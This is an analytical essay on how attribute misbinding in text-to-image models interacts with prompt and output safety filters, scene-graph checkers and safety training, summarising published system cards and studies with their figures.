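Fewer omissions can even lead to more misbound pictures, because an attribute that the model leaves out can't land on the wrong person. If a model draws the handcuffs in half of its pictures and misplaces them in 20% of those, 10% of all its pictures are misbound. If training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to 15%, the misbound share rises to 13.5%, even though both figures have improved. Diffusion DPO increased the number of objects drawn but didn't improve colour binding, which suggests that this could happen in practice.

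A model that binds attributes more accurately also serves harmful requests better. Someone who wants a fake picture of a real mayor under arrest benefits from accurate binding as much as the person who wants the publicity photograph. *EPIC* and *ATLAS* both acknowledge that better control over composition could help people make misleading images. Total harm could therefore rise while accidental harm falls, though this doesn't weaken the argument about benign prompts.

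A direct test would need fairly few resources. Researchers could write benign prompts that each give a damaging attribute to one of two people, generate pictures with and without a binding method, and have people count the pictures in which the wrong person has the attribute. If that happened in 10% of pictures without the method, about 430 pictures in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 5%.

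## Tests of filters on prompts and finished pictures

Better binding keeps misplaced attributes out of the picture, while safety filters try to keep harmful pictures from the user without changing the image model. Filters therefore act on the last of the three factors, the chance that a harmful picture gets through. How well they work against misbinding depends on the information they receive.

### What each filter receives

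A prompt filter checks a benign request before the model has made any error, so it can prevent the harm only by refusing the request. The user then loses the correct picture the model would usually have drawn.

An output filter can detect visible harm but may miss harm that depends on which person has which attribute. A checker that receives both the prompt and the picture has enough information to detect that the wrong man is wearing the handcuffs, but it must first identify the mayor.

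| Filter | Stage blood on the bystander | Handcuffs on the mayor |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | No sign of the error | No sign of the error |
| Output filter | Visible blood | A man in handcuffs, like the correct picture |
| Checker with prompt and picture | Visible blood, and a mismatch | A mismatch, if it can tell the men apart |

Face recognition is a cruder protection. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI added an output filter that removes pictures of public figures. Such a filter could stop the false picture of a famous mayor without detecting the handcuffs, but it would also block the harmless publicity photograph.

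### DALL-E 3's classifier for suggestive pictures

In 2023 OpenAI described how it built another DALL-E 3 output filter, which detects sexually suggestive pictures. The filter uses CLIP's picture encoder, unchanged, to turn the picture into numbers, and a small added network turns these into a score.

The classifier's first version was trained on pictures that took their labels from a text filter, which classified each prompt as safe or unsafe. OpenAI found that some of these labels were wrong because unsafe prompts could still produce safe pictures. The opposite error matters more for misbinding, because a harmful picture from a harmless prompt is labeled safe and the classifier learns to let it through. OpenAI corrected the labels with a Microsoft service that scores the picture itself, and chose the score threshold by checking 1,024 pictures by hand.

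The classifier also missed pictures in which only a small area was offensive. To teach it to look at details, the team took harmless pictures and covered a random 20% of each with a suggestive one. A classifier could do well on these just by spotting pasted patches, so the team made matching copies with a harmless picture in the same place. Finally, the classifier scored three parts of each non-square picture instead of just the centre, and used the highest score.

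OpenAI tested the classifier on 64 unsafe pictures, many of them with small offensive areas. It measured false alarms on a different test set:

| Version | Detected out of 64 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 1 (1.6%) | 22.3% |
| Better training settings | 7 (10.9%) | 16.9% |
| Corrected labels | 24 (37.5%) | 9.6% |
| More corrected data | 31 (48.4%) | 10.6% |
| Pasted areas | 41 (64.1%) | 10.4% |
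| Three parts of each picture | 50 (78.1%) | 10.4% |

Correcting the labels added 17 detections and the pasted areas added 10, though with only 64 pictures the size of each gain is uncertain. False alarms fell by half across both changes, to 10.4%, but that rate may not apply to everyday pictures because OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose the harmless ones. Pasting might also help a filter detect a patch of blood on a bystander's shirt, but OpenAI used it only for suggestive content.

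When the classifier flagged a picture, DALL-E 3 generated it again, with the classifier steering the process away from anything it would flag. The user still received a picture. The released version, which used this method, had the 0.7% rate of suggestive pictures on harmless prompts chosen to provoke them. OpenAI doesn't give the rate for the early version, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Automatic classifiers judged these tests as well, so the results leave out any suggestive pictures they missed.

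This kind of steering suits content that should not appear at all. A similar classifier for handcuffs would push the model towards a picture without any. This would protect the mayor, but the magician would lose his handcuffs too, so an omission would replace the misbinding.

### OpenAI's filters in 2026

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, describes two layers of checks. One checks the request before it reaches the image model. The other is a monitor that checks everything that goes into the image model and then the finished picture. The monitor is a model that can process text and pictures, and OpenAI trained it to reason about the company's content policies.

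OpenAI tested these layers with prompts it wrote to produce violations. It ran a grading model on each picture ten times and used the consensus to decide whether the picture broke the rules. OpenAI then worked out which of the violating pictures each layer would have caught. It ran the test in standard mode and in thinking mode, where the system reasons and can use tools before it draws.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
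|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the picture check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

Thinking mode produced fewer violations because OpenAI trained it to turn hostile requests into safe pictures. About 99% of attempts ended safely in both modes.

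When a prompt is benign, the prompt check has nothing to find, so only the picture check can catch a harmful picture. In standard mode, the picture check missed 87 of the 685 violating pictures (12.7%), more than three times as many as got past both checks combined. In thinking mode it missed 107 of 464 (23.1%). For visible harm from misbinding, these rates are better estimates of the last factor than the combined rates, although pictures from hostile prompts may be easier or harder to recognise than those from benign ones. We can infer little from them about relational harm, because the grading model could have missed it too.

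OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) followed in September. A language model now checks requests, and OpenAI describes the monitor as trained to reason about "prompt intent" as well as policies. The release has two image models, the flagship GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. OpenAI again used prompts written to produce violations:

| Outcome | Images 2.0 | Sunburst | Flare |
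|---|---|---|---|
| Safe picture | 75.2% | 77.0% | 79.4% |
| Blocked | 23.1% | 21.9% | 19.2% |
| Unsafe picture shown | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |

Sunburst's rate of unsafe pictures was a third lower than its predecessor's, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI's test counts only the prompts for which the two systems had different outcomes, and there were too few of these to rule out chance. No category showed a significant difference either. The rate fell from 1.93% to 0.64% for violence and gore, and rose from 2.45% to 2.86% for wrongdoing. In the category closest to the example of the handcuffed mayor, a mixed one that includes compromising depictions of real people, it fell from 2.08% to 1.64%.

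The two cards can't be compared directly. The April figures for Images 2.0 imply that 0.9% of pictures were unsafe and undetected, but the September card gives 1.64% for the same product, so the tests must differ.

OpenAI warns in both cards that its prompts do not represent everyday use. It does not report in either card how often a benign prompt leads to an unsafe picture, or how often the filters block a harmless one. It is also unclear whether reasoning about intent helps with misbinding. A monitor that compares the request with the picture could detect that the handcuffs are on the wrong man. But a monitor that mainly checks for bad intentions will find none, and may therefore be more likely to allow the picture.

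Google has published less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for Nano Banana 2, lists safety evaluations, attempts by specialists to provoke violations, and filtering, but gives no rate of unsafe pictures or refusals. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) doesn't give these rates either. Both cards report that the models sometimes confuse left and right, which could put an attribute on the wrong person when a prompt identifies people by where they stand.

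### Moderation services compared with human judgement

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, October 2026), an outside test, shows how much filters differ by type of harm. The researchers collected 1,500 pictures from five openly available models. A sixth of the prompts were ordinary news captions, and the rest were harmful versions of such captions. Eight people rated the pictures, with at least four votes per picture. The researchers then compared these ratings with the verdicts of three moderation services: OpenAI's Moderation API, Amazon's Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma.

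In the table, the first number is precision, the percentage of flagged pictures that people considered harmful. The second is recall, the percentage of harmful pictures that the service flagged.

| Type of harm | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 93.4 / 68.6 | 93.7 / 63.4 | 59.3 / 37.2 |
| Sexual content | 98.2 / 30.4 | 64.7 / 70.7 | 10.0 / 20.1 |
| Self-harm | 93.3 / 14.9 | 17.5 / 64.9 | 9.4 / 58.5 |
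| Hate speech | 3.5 / 4.3 | 100 / 6.8 | 22.4 / 56.0 |
| Stereotypes | 5.2 / 8.2 | 0 / 0 | 9.9 / 31.7 |

Some of the low recall is due to the threshold for flagging a picture. OpenAI's service would score a picture with self-harm higher than one without it about 95% of the time, but it flags only the clearest cases. A lower threshold would catch more pictures with self-harm but also raise more false alarms.

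No threshold would fix the results for stereotypes. The three services got the same comparison right 46% to 49% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. This is partly because OpenAI's service and ShieldGemma have no category for stereotypes, so the researchers used the highest score in any category. People also agreed less about stereotypes than about violence (0.62 against 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). Stereotypes are still the closest the study comes to relational harm, since a stereotype often depends on who is doing what. Two of these services would have a fair chance of flagging blood on a bystander but probably would not flag a picture that reversed a doctor's and a patient's ethnicities.

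Newer checkers try to take more account of context. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *T2ISafety* that checkers built on CLIP often misjudge context, and they trained a multimodal language model on 68,000 pictures that people had labelled. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) reports 91.8% accuracy on risky pictures for a fairly small model that uses people's written explanations of why a picture is risky. The paper's prompts had already produced risky pictures, so the result doesn't extend to benign prompts.

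### Filters that read relations

Some filters first convert the picture into a scene graph, a list of the entities in it, their attributes and the relations between them. A fight might become "man (aggressive) – hitting – woman (distressed)". In *USD* (August 2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced this approach for detecting unsafe generated pictures. They argue that harm often lies in what entities do to one another, which a classifier that processes the picture as a whole can easily miss.

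Akyon and Temizel (2026), in *SenBen*, summarise how the USD filter works. One program outlines the entities, a second describes them, and a text classifier labels the resulting graph as safe or unsafe. The accompanying data set has 1,300 pictures. On average, the filter's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was nearly twice that of earlier methods. The filter could also locate the unsafe part of a picture, and it removed 95% of the harmful content in an editing test.

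Knowing the relations is not enough to detect the mayor's problem, though. Suppose that the filter describes the correct picture and the misbound one in simple terms:

- **Correct picture:** man (handcuffed) – shaking hands with – man
- **Misbound picture:** man (handcuffed) – shaking hands with – man

The graphs are identical unless the filter also records clothing. In that case, the handcuffs are on the man in the tailcoat in one graph and on the man with the chain of office in the other. But both are still harmless scenes to a classifier that does not receive the prompt. To find the error, a program would need to build a second graph from the prompt and compare it with the picture's graph. The USD filter classifies the picture's graph without making this comparison.

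Such a comparison would also be only as reliable as the graphs. If the software leaves the handcuffs out of a graph, it misses the error, and if it attaches them to the wrong man when the picture is correct, it raises a false alarm. Akyon and Temizel built a harder test from 13,999 film frames, with 28 attributes and 14 relations. Their own compact model had an average recall of 0.413 across types of harm and across content labels, objects, attributes and relations, where 1 would mean finding everything. They report that only Google's Gemini models did better at producing full graphs.

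Sorting scenes into safe and unsafe is easier than listing everything in them. In *VSG-Safe*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues extended the USD approach to video, where one shot may show a knife and a later shot may show the person being threatened with it. Their filter reached an F1 of 97.06% for unsafe relations. This result is encouraging for threats and assaults, which are unsafe whoever commits them, but less so for relational harm.

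### What the prompt adds to a judgement

Showing the checker the prompt can change its verdict a great deal. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, generated pictures from 1,785 harmful prompts and had three vision-language models decide by majority vote whether each was harmful. They did this once with the prompt and once without it. The effect is clearest for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which refused almost nothing. These are the percentages of its prompts that led to a picture the models considered harmful:

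| Category | With the prompt | Without the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 81.5% | 47.0% |
| Illegal activities | 78.2% | 26.4% |
| Sexual content | 60.3% | 9.9% |
| Discrimination | 80.9% | 4.6% |
| All nine categories | 80.5% | 29.3% |

The difference was largest for discrimination, where the harm often depends on who the people are supposed to be. In one published example, the prompt describes people planning an arson attack, but the picture looks like a meeting, with people leaning over a table covered in papers.

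This doesn't prove that the verdicts were more accurate when the judging models saw the prompt. The models may have reacted to the prompt's words even when the picture didn't show what they described. Cheng and colleagues had people check the labels on the prompts, but report no such check on the pictures.

The experiment also differs from misbinding, because the prompt made an innocent-looking picture seem worse. In the mayor example, the prompt is innocent and the checker has to detect that the picture departs from it. On the study's benign prompts, showing the checker the prompt made much less difference. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the share of prompts with a picture judged harmful was 10.8% when the checker had the prompt and 9.1% when it didn't. For DALL-E 3 through its programming interface (API), the shares were 6.4% and 7.3%.

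One reason may be that the judging models had to decide whether the picture was unsafe in a given category, not whether each attribute was on the right person. "Which man is wearing handcuffs?" would be a more direct test. Binding benchmarks already include such questions about the colours of birds and kites.

### Harmless requests that filters refuse

*OVERT* mainly measures wrongful refusals. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to write benign prompts that sound dangerous, such as one for a scene from a stage production of *Macbeth* with a bloody dagger. They kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, tended to refuse. The main comparison uses 1,800 of these prompts, or 900 for DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT.

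| System | Benign prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| DALL-E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |

Systems that handled more harmful prompts safely, either by refusing them or by drawing a picture that the judging models considered harmless, also refused more benign prompts. The rank correlation across models and groups of categories was 0.898, where 1 would be a perfect match. The trade-off isn't rigid, because DALL-E 3 refused about half as many benign prompts through its API as FLUX1.1-Pro did and still handled more of the harmful ones safely. For illegal activities, FLUX1.1-Pro refused a larger share of the benign prompts (72.5%) than of the harmful ones (58.4%).

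For violence, FLUX1.1-Pro refused 86.5% of prompts, Imagen 3 refused 32.5%, and DALL-E 3 through the API refused 15%. The refusal rates are much higher than an ordinary user would experience, because the prompts are a selection of difficult cases. But these prompts are more relevant to misbinding than a random sample, because the words that make misbinding dangerous, such as "blood" or "handcuffs", also tend to trigger filters. Each refusal prevents a misplaced wound but also denies the user the picture they wanted, such as one of *Macbeth*.

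Despite the filters, between 5.4% and 10.8% of the benign prompts produced a picture that the judging models labeled harmful. This is well above the roughly 1% that Friedrich and colleagues found for safe prompts. But copyright problems account for much of the harmful share, and the study did not investigate causes, so the results don't show how often harmful misbinding occurs.

The systems in this comparison date from 2023 and 2024, and comparable figures for newer ones are hard to find. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum about the model of that name, a user complains that the safety filter has begun to block ordinary fashion pictures and has made the tool useless for professional work. The complaint is plausible, but it doesn't show how many such pictures the filter blocks.

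### Rare harm and false alarms

Even an accurate output filter will block mostly harmless pictures if harmful ones are rare. The share of blocked pictures that are harmful is:

share = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the share of all pictures that are harmful, r is the filter's recall, and f is the share of harmless pictures that the filter flags.

Take the invented scenario in which one million benign prompts produce 500 harmful pictures. A filter that catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest blocks 300 harmful pictures and 9,995 harmless ones. Only 2.9% of the blocked pictures are harmful, about one in 34. The table adds three variations, also with invented numbers:

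| Filter | Harmful pictures blocked | Harmful pictures shown | Harmless pictures blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 1% | 300 | 200 | 9,995 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 3% | 400 | 100 | 29,985 |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 300 | 200 | about 1,000 |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 1%, but checks only 10,000 pictures with risky prompts | 300 | 200 | 95 |

The second filter halves the number of harmful pictures that users see, but it blocks about 20,000 more harmless ones, or 200 for each additional harmful picture it catches.

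In the moderation study, OpenAI's service had a precision of 93.4% for violence, but about a third of the pictures in that sample were violent. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 2.5% of the nonviolent ones. If only 500 pictures in a million were violent, the same rates would give 343 correct flags and about 25,000 false ones, a precision of just over 1%. Ordinary prompts should cause fewer false alarms, since the service flagged only 0.1% to 0.8% of the pictures from unaltered news captions, depending on the image model. Even if it wrongly flagged only 0.1%, most of the flagged pictures would be harmless.

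In the last row of the table, the prompt is used only to select which pictures the filter checks, and no requests are refused. Misbinding can cause harm only when the prompt contains a damaging attribute, so the filter can skip all the pictures of kites and bagels. If 10,000 of the million prompts give someone such an attribute, all 500 harmful pictures come from those prompts. The filter then blocks 95 harmless pictures instead of 9,995, and about three quarters of the pictures it blocks are harmful.

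This calculation assumes a recall of 60%, which is realistic for visible blood but untested for handcuffs on the wrong man. A developer could also follow DALL-E 3 and redraw a flagged picture instead of blocking it. A false alarm would then mean a short wait for the user, although the second picture could also contain a binding error.

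## How safety training affects binding

Safety training, unlike filtering, changes the image model itself so that it stops producing certain content, usually nudity and sometimes violence. Developers can remove pictures from the training data, or adjust the image-making network or the text encoder. Harmless prompts go through the same altered model, so their pictures can change too.

### Pushing unsafe prompts away

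Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, adjust only the text encoder. They keep a frozen copy of the original encoder and train a second copy on 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts from a prompt-sharing site:

1. Both copies turn an unsafe prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training turns the new embedding away from the old one until the two are at right angles.
2. Both copies process a safe prompt. Training keeps the new embedding as close as possible to the old one.
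3. The program combines the two goals in one loss, adjusts the second copy to lower it, and repeats.

loss = mean ‖new(s) − old(s)‖ + 0.2 × mean |cos(new(u), old(u))|

Here s is a safe prompt and u is an unsafe one. The first term is the distance between a safe prompt's new and original embeddings. The second is 1 when an unsafe prompt's new embedding points the same way as its original and 0 when the two are at right angles. The image-generating network stays the same, but it now receives unfamiliar embeddings for unsafe prompts. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, this reduced the number of exposed body parts that a detector found in images from hand-written unsafe prompts by about 99%.

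Safe prompts can still shift because the same parameters process both safe and unsafe prompts. The loss's first term compares each safe prompt only with its own earlier version. Nothing in the loss directly preserves the difference between "a red ball and a brown dog" and "a brown ball and a red dog". That difference may already be small.

To check for side effects, the researchers generated an image from each safe prompt before and after training, using the same starting noise, and measured the visual difference with LPIPS, where 0 means identical. SafeText scored about 0.21, and six other methods scored 0.50 to 0.67. This is encouraging, because images that barely change can't contain many new errors. But LPIPS measures only how much an image changed, not whether the change affected a cloud or who is wearing the handcuffs.

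### What the usual measures leave out

Developers usually test harmless prompts with two other measures. FID compares the statistics of many generated pictures with those of real photographs. It doesn't use the prompts, so a realistic green kite doesn't worsen the score even if the prompt asked for a black one. CLIPScore compares the numbers CLIP produces for a picture with those it produces for the prompt, so it has CLIP's weakness with swapped attributes.

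In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) retested eight safety methods with TIFA, which uses questions to score how well an image matches its prompt. In *TIFA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had a language model list the elements of each prompt and write two questions about each element. For "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", the word "wet" leads to "Is the dog wet?" and "Is the dog wet or dry?". A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the program drops any question on which the two models disagree. A vision-language model then answers the remaining questions from the image, and the score is the share of correct answers. In the original TIFA study, TIFA scores correlated with human ratings at 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore.

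Yousaf and colleagues generated one picture for each of TIFA's 4,081 prompts. The table also shows how often hostile or unsafe prompts still produced nudity. SAGE is the team's own method.

| Method | Nudity from unsafe prompts | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 67.6% | 17.2 | 26.5 | 76.3 |
| DES | 1.0% | 16.2 | 25.5 | 71.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4% | 20.7 | 23.9 | 63.1 |
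| STEREO | 2.5% | 21.7 | 24.6 | 69.9 |
| MACE | 7.4% | 24.9 | 23.8 | 62.6 |
| RECE | 18.1% | 17.5 | 26.0 | 74.8 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 35.1% | 32.3 | 22.4 | 60.7 |
| Safe-CLIP | 38.1% | 33.4 | 22.3 | 60.1 |
| SLD | 59.8% | 21.9 | 25.5 | 73.9 |
| SAGE | 1.2% | 15.9 | 26.4 | 75.4 |

DES best illustrates the illusion in the title. Its FID improved and its CLIPScore fell by one point, but its TIFA score fell by 4.7 points. CLIPScore and TIFA still rank the methods almost identically, so CLIPScore does reflect the damage. Its main weakness is that it doesn't show how large the loss is or where it occurs. For DES, CLIPScore was about the same in every category of prompt, including food, where TIFA fell by 13 points.

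These are the TIFA scores for eight of the eleven categories:

| Method | Objects | Food | Colours | Materials | Other attributes | Counts | Actions | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9 | 84.1 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 79.6 | 63.6 | 68.2 | 52.9 |
| DES | 73.2 | 71.1 | 73.7 | 74.6 | 77.4 | 59.3 | 63.5 | 51.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 67.1 | 68.7 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 68.0 | 44.5 | 49.9 | 41.9 |
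| STEREO | 71.7 | 79.4 | 73.7 | 77.5 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 58.3 | 48.2 |
| MACE | 62.9 | 54.9 | 62.5 | 68.9 | 69.6 | 55.5 | 53.9 | 47.4 |
| RECE | 78.4 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 85.7 | 77.6 | 61.1 | 65.6 | 50.9 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 58.6 | 58.5 | 69.1 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 55.9 | 46.1 | 43.7 |
| Safe-CLIP | 59.0 | 58.1 | 69.5 | 75.2 | 71.4 | 56.6 | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| SLD | 77.3 | 82.3 | 77.8 | 81.3 | 76.8 | 63.0 | 63.2 | 50.4 |
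| SAGE | 77.6 | 83.5 | 79.6 | 83.7 | 80.1 | 61.1 | 66.3 | 53.8 |

Many of the attribute errors probably occur because the model leaves out the object that should have the attribute. Safe-CLIP lost about 20 points on objects but only 8 on other attributes. AdvUnlearn showed a similar pattern on GenEval. It coloured single objects about as well as the original model (72.9% against 73.4%), but it drew both of two requested objects in only 20.5% of pictures, down from 34.9%. The team left out GenEval's colour-binding task because Stable Diffusion 1.4 was already too poor at it.

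TIFA can also miss leakage. In the example of the mayor and the handcuffed magician, it would check whether the magician is handcuffed, so a picture with both men in handcuffs would pass.

### Prompts that move closer together

Yousaf and colleagues trace the loss to the text encoder, where they found that safety training had packed the embeddings of harmless prompts more tightly. They measured this as:

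spread = mean of ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²

Here zᵢ is the embedding of prompt i, scaled to length 1, and z̄ is the average of the embeddings. Two embeddings at right angles have a spread of 0.5, which falls to 0.25 if training brings them to 60 degrees apart. The team also listed each prompt's nearest neighbours before and after training, and measured the overlap as the number of prompts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If four of five neighbours stay the same, the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67.

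DES kept 80% of the original spread and had a neighbour overlap of 0.52. AdvUnlearn, which did worse on TIFA, kept about 71% and had an overlap of 0.50. Within DES, the categories that contracted most also lost the most accuracy (a correlation of −0.86), and food had the largest loss of both spread and accuracy.

SAGE tests whether this link is causal. It adds two penalties to DES's training. One applies whenever the spread falls below its original value, and the other preserves the pattern of similarities between each safe prompt and its 15 nearest neighbours. Preserving the old pattern could also restore links to nudity, so SAGE adds the embedding for "nudity" to the safe prompts before calculating the second penalty. In a smaller test, 1.1% of unsafe prompts produced nudity with this step and 4.3% without it.

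| Penalties added to DES | TIFA | Nudity from unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 71.6 | 1.0% |
| Spread only | 74.5 | 1.1% |
| Neighbours only | 76.0 | 1.7% |
| Both (SAGE) | 75.4 | 1.2% |

Accuracy recovered when the researchers preserved the arrangement of the prompts, and this result is stronger evidence than the correlation. Keeping each prompt near the right neighbours seems to matter more than keeping the prompts spread out. But contraction can't be the only cause of the accuracy losses, because MACE and STEREO adjust the image-generating network instead of the encoder and still lost 13.7 and 6.4 points.

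SAGE recovered about four fifths of what DES had lost. Scores for colours and other attributes returned to roughly their original level, but scores for counts stayed 2.5 points lower. The recovery was less complete on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where TIFA was 75.7 with SAGE and 79.1 without any safety training, and the colour score was 4.6 points lower.

All the models in this study date from 2022. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) covers newer ones, though it steers them during generation instead of training them. As steering got stronger, FLUX.1-schnell lost little accuracy on safe prompts, while Z-Image-Turbo lost accuracy faster. The test used a CLIP-based measure, so it may have missed errors in individual attributes.

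### An attribute without its object

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of misbinding. The researchers used six methods to erase the concept of an everyday object from Stable Diffusion, then prompted the model for that object with an attribute and a second object without one. After they erased benches, for example, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird.

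| | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute on the erased object, as requested | 91–92% | 24–35% |
| Attribute on the other object | 35–36% | 52–62% |

The ranges cover the six methods and four automatic judges. The rate before erasure is high, perhaps because many objects are naturally small, green or wooden, but the increase of 17 to 26 percentage points is clear. In the bench example, the attention map for "wooden" moved from the bench to the bird. This is leakage in the strict sense, caused by training meant to remove content. The researchers tested only sizes, colours and materials as attributes, and excluded people from their list of objects.

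### Safety that later training undoes

The removal of content may not last. Users often train openly available models further on their own harmless pictures, for example to learn a drawing style. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, measure safety, prompt adherence, quality and robustness, meaning how well safety survives such training. They combine the four with a harmonic mean, which one low score pulls down sharply:

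SPQR = 4 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/Q + 1/R)

These are results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 after further training on about 5,000 everyday photographs:

| Method | Safety | Prompt adherence | Quality | Robustness | SPQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.938 | 0.973 | 0.934 | 0.980 | 0.956 |
| UCE | 0.926 | 0.977 | 0.919 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| ESD | 0.936 | 0.963 | 0.950 | 0.684 | 0.866 |
| MACE | 0.996 | 0.890 | 0.907 | 0.657 | 0.842 |
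| STEREO | 0.992 | 0.927 | 0.902 | 0.383 | 0.689 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.894 | 0.953 | 0.780 | 0.159 | 0.411 |

STEREO was one of the safest methods at first but one of the least robust. Picture quality improved for every method after the further training, so a developer who checked only quality could overlook the loss of safety. Captions in Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi usually did more damage than English ones, and UCE's robustness fell to 0.571. Repeating the safety training restored 86% of the original safety for RECE and 60% for FMN, a weaker method.

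The robustness scores are useful for ranking at most, because they don't fit the published formula, 1/(1 + exp(increase in harmfulness)). One method, SalUn, scored 1.000 after the lightest further training. The formula gives that score only if harmfulness falls by more than seven points out of 100, but SalUn's harmfulness was only 0.2 to begin with. The prompt adherence score is based on CLIPScore, which may be why AdvUnlearn gets 0.953 for adherence despite its large loss on TIFA.

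### Who disappeared from DALL-E 2's training data

Developers can also remove content before training. In 2022 OpenAI described filtering violent and sexual images out of DALL-E 2's training data. To check the filters, it trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version generated more men than women, and the filtered version generated almost only men. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers used for filtering might also be biased.

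OpenAI corrected this by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight. A second classifier estimated the probability that each picture came from the unfiltered collection, and a picture with a probability of 80% counted four times (0.8/0.2). The reweighting reduced the changes for both words to about 1%.

The shift towards male CEOs reflects an association rather than misbinding. But misplaced attributes tend to follow familiar arrangements, so a filter that makes female CEOs rarer in the training data could also make a model more likely to swap the genders when a user asks for a female CEO and a male assistant. OpenAI does not report testing such prompts.

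### Could safety training cause harmful misbinding?

These studies show more attribute errors on ordinary prompts after safety training, and Saha and colleagues show that some of these errors are true leakage. None of the studies shows that safety training caused a harmful misbinding. Whether harm rises or falls depends on whether the training also removes the attribute that would cause the harm.

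AdvUnlearn often removes blood. Yousaf and colleagues also tested it on prompts about violence, where it lowered the share of harmful pictures from 41.9% to 9.3%, a factor of 0.22. Its error rate on TIFA's "other attributes" rose from 20.4% to 32.0%, a factor of 1.57. If both changes applied to misplaced blood, it would fall to about 35% of its original rate (1.57 × 0.22). This estimate is rough because the two results come from different prompts and different versions of Stable Diffusion.

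Removing harmful images from the training data may do little for ordinary users, because Friedrich and colleagues found that safe prompts rarely led to visible harm whatever the training data. Hu, Jiang and Gong also point out that a model trained only on harmless pictures can still piece together a harmful one. Misplaced ketchup, for example, can look like blood.

Relational harm has no such offset. Training against nudity and gore does not remove handcuffs, prison uniforms or ethnicities from a model's images, because these are harmless when assigned to the right person. If misbinding rose by the same factor of 1.57, images that mistakenly show a mayor in handcuffs could become 57% more common.

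Visible harm could also increase if training removed an object but not its attribute. Suppose a developer trained a model to stop generating knives, and a user asked for an actor's prop knife covered in stage blood, with a bystander watching. The blood would then have no object to attach to, like "wooden" when the bench disappeared, and could end up on the bystander. Researchers could test this with Saha and colleagues' method by adding people and injuries to the prompts.
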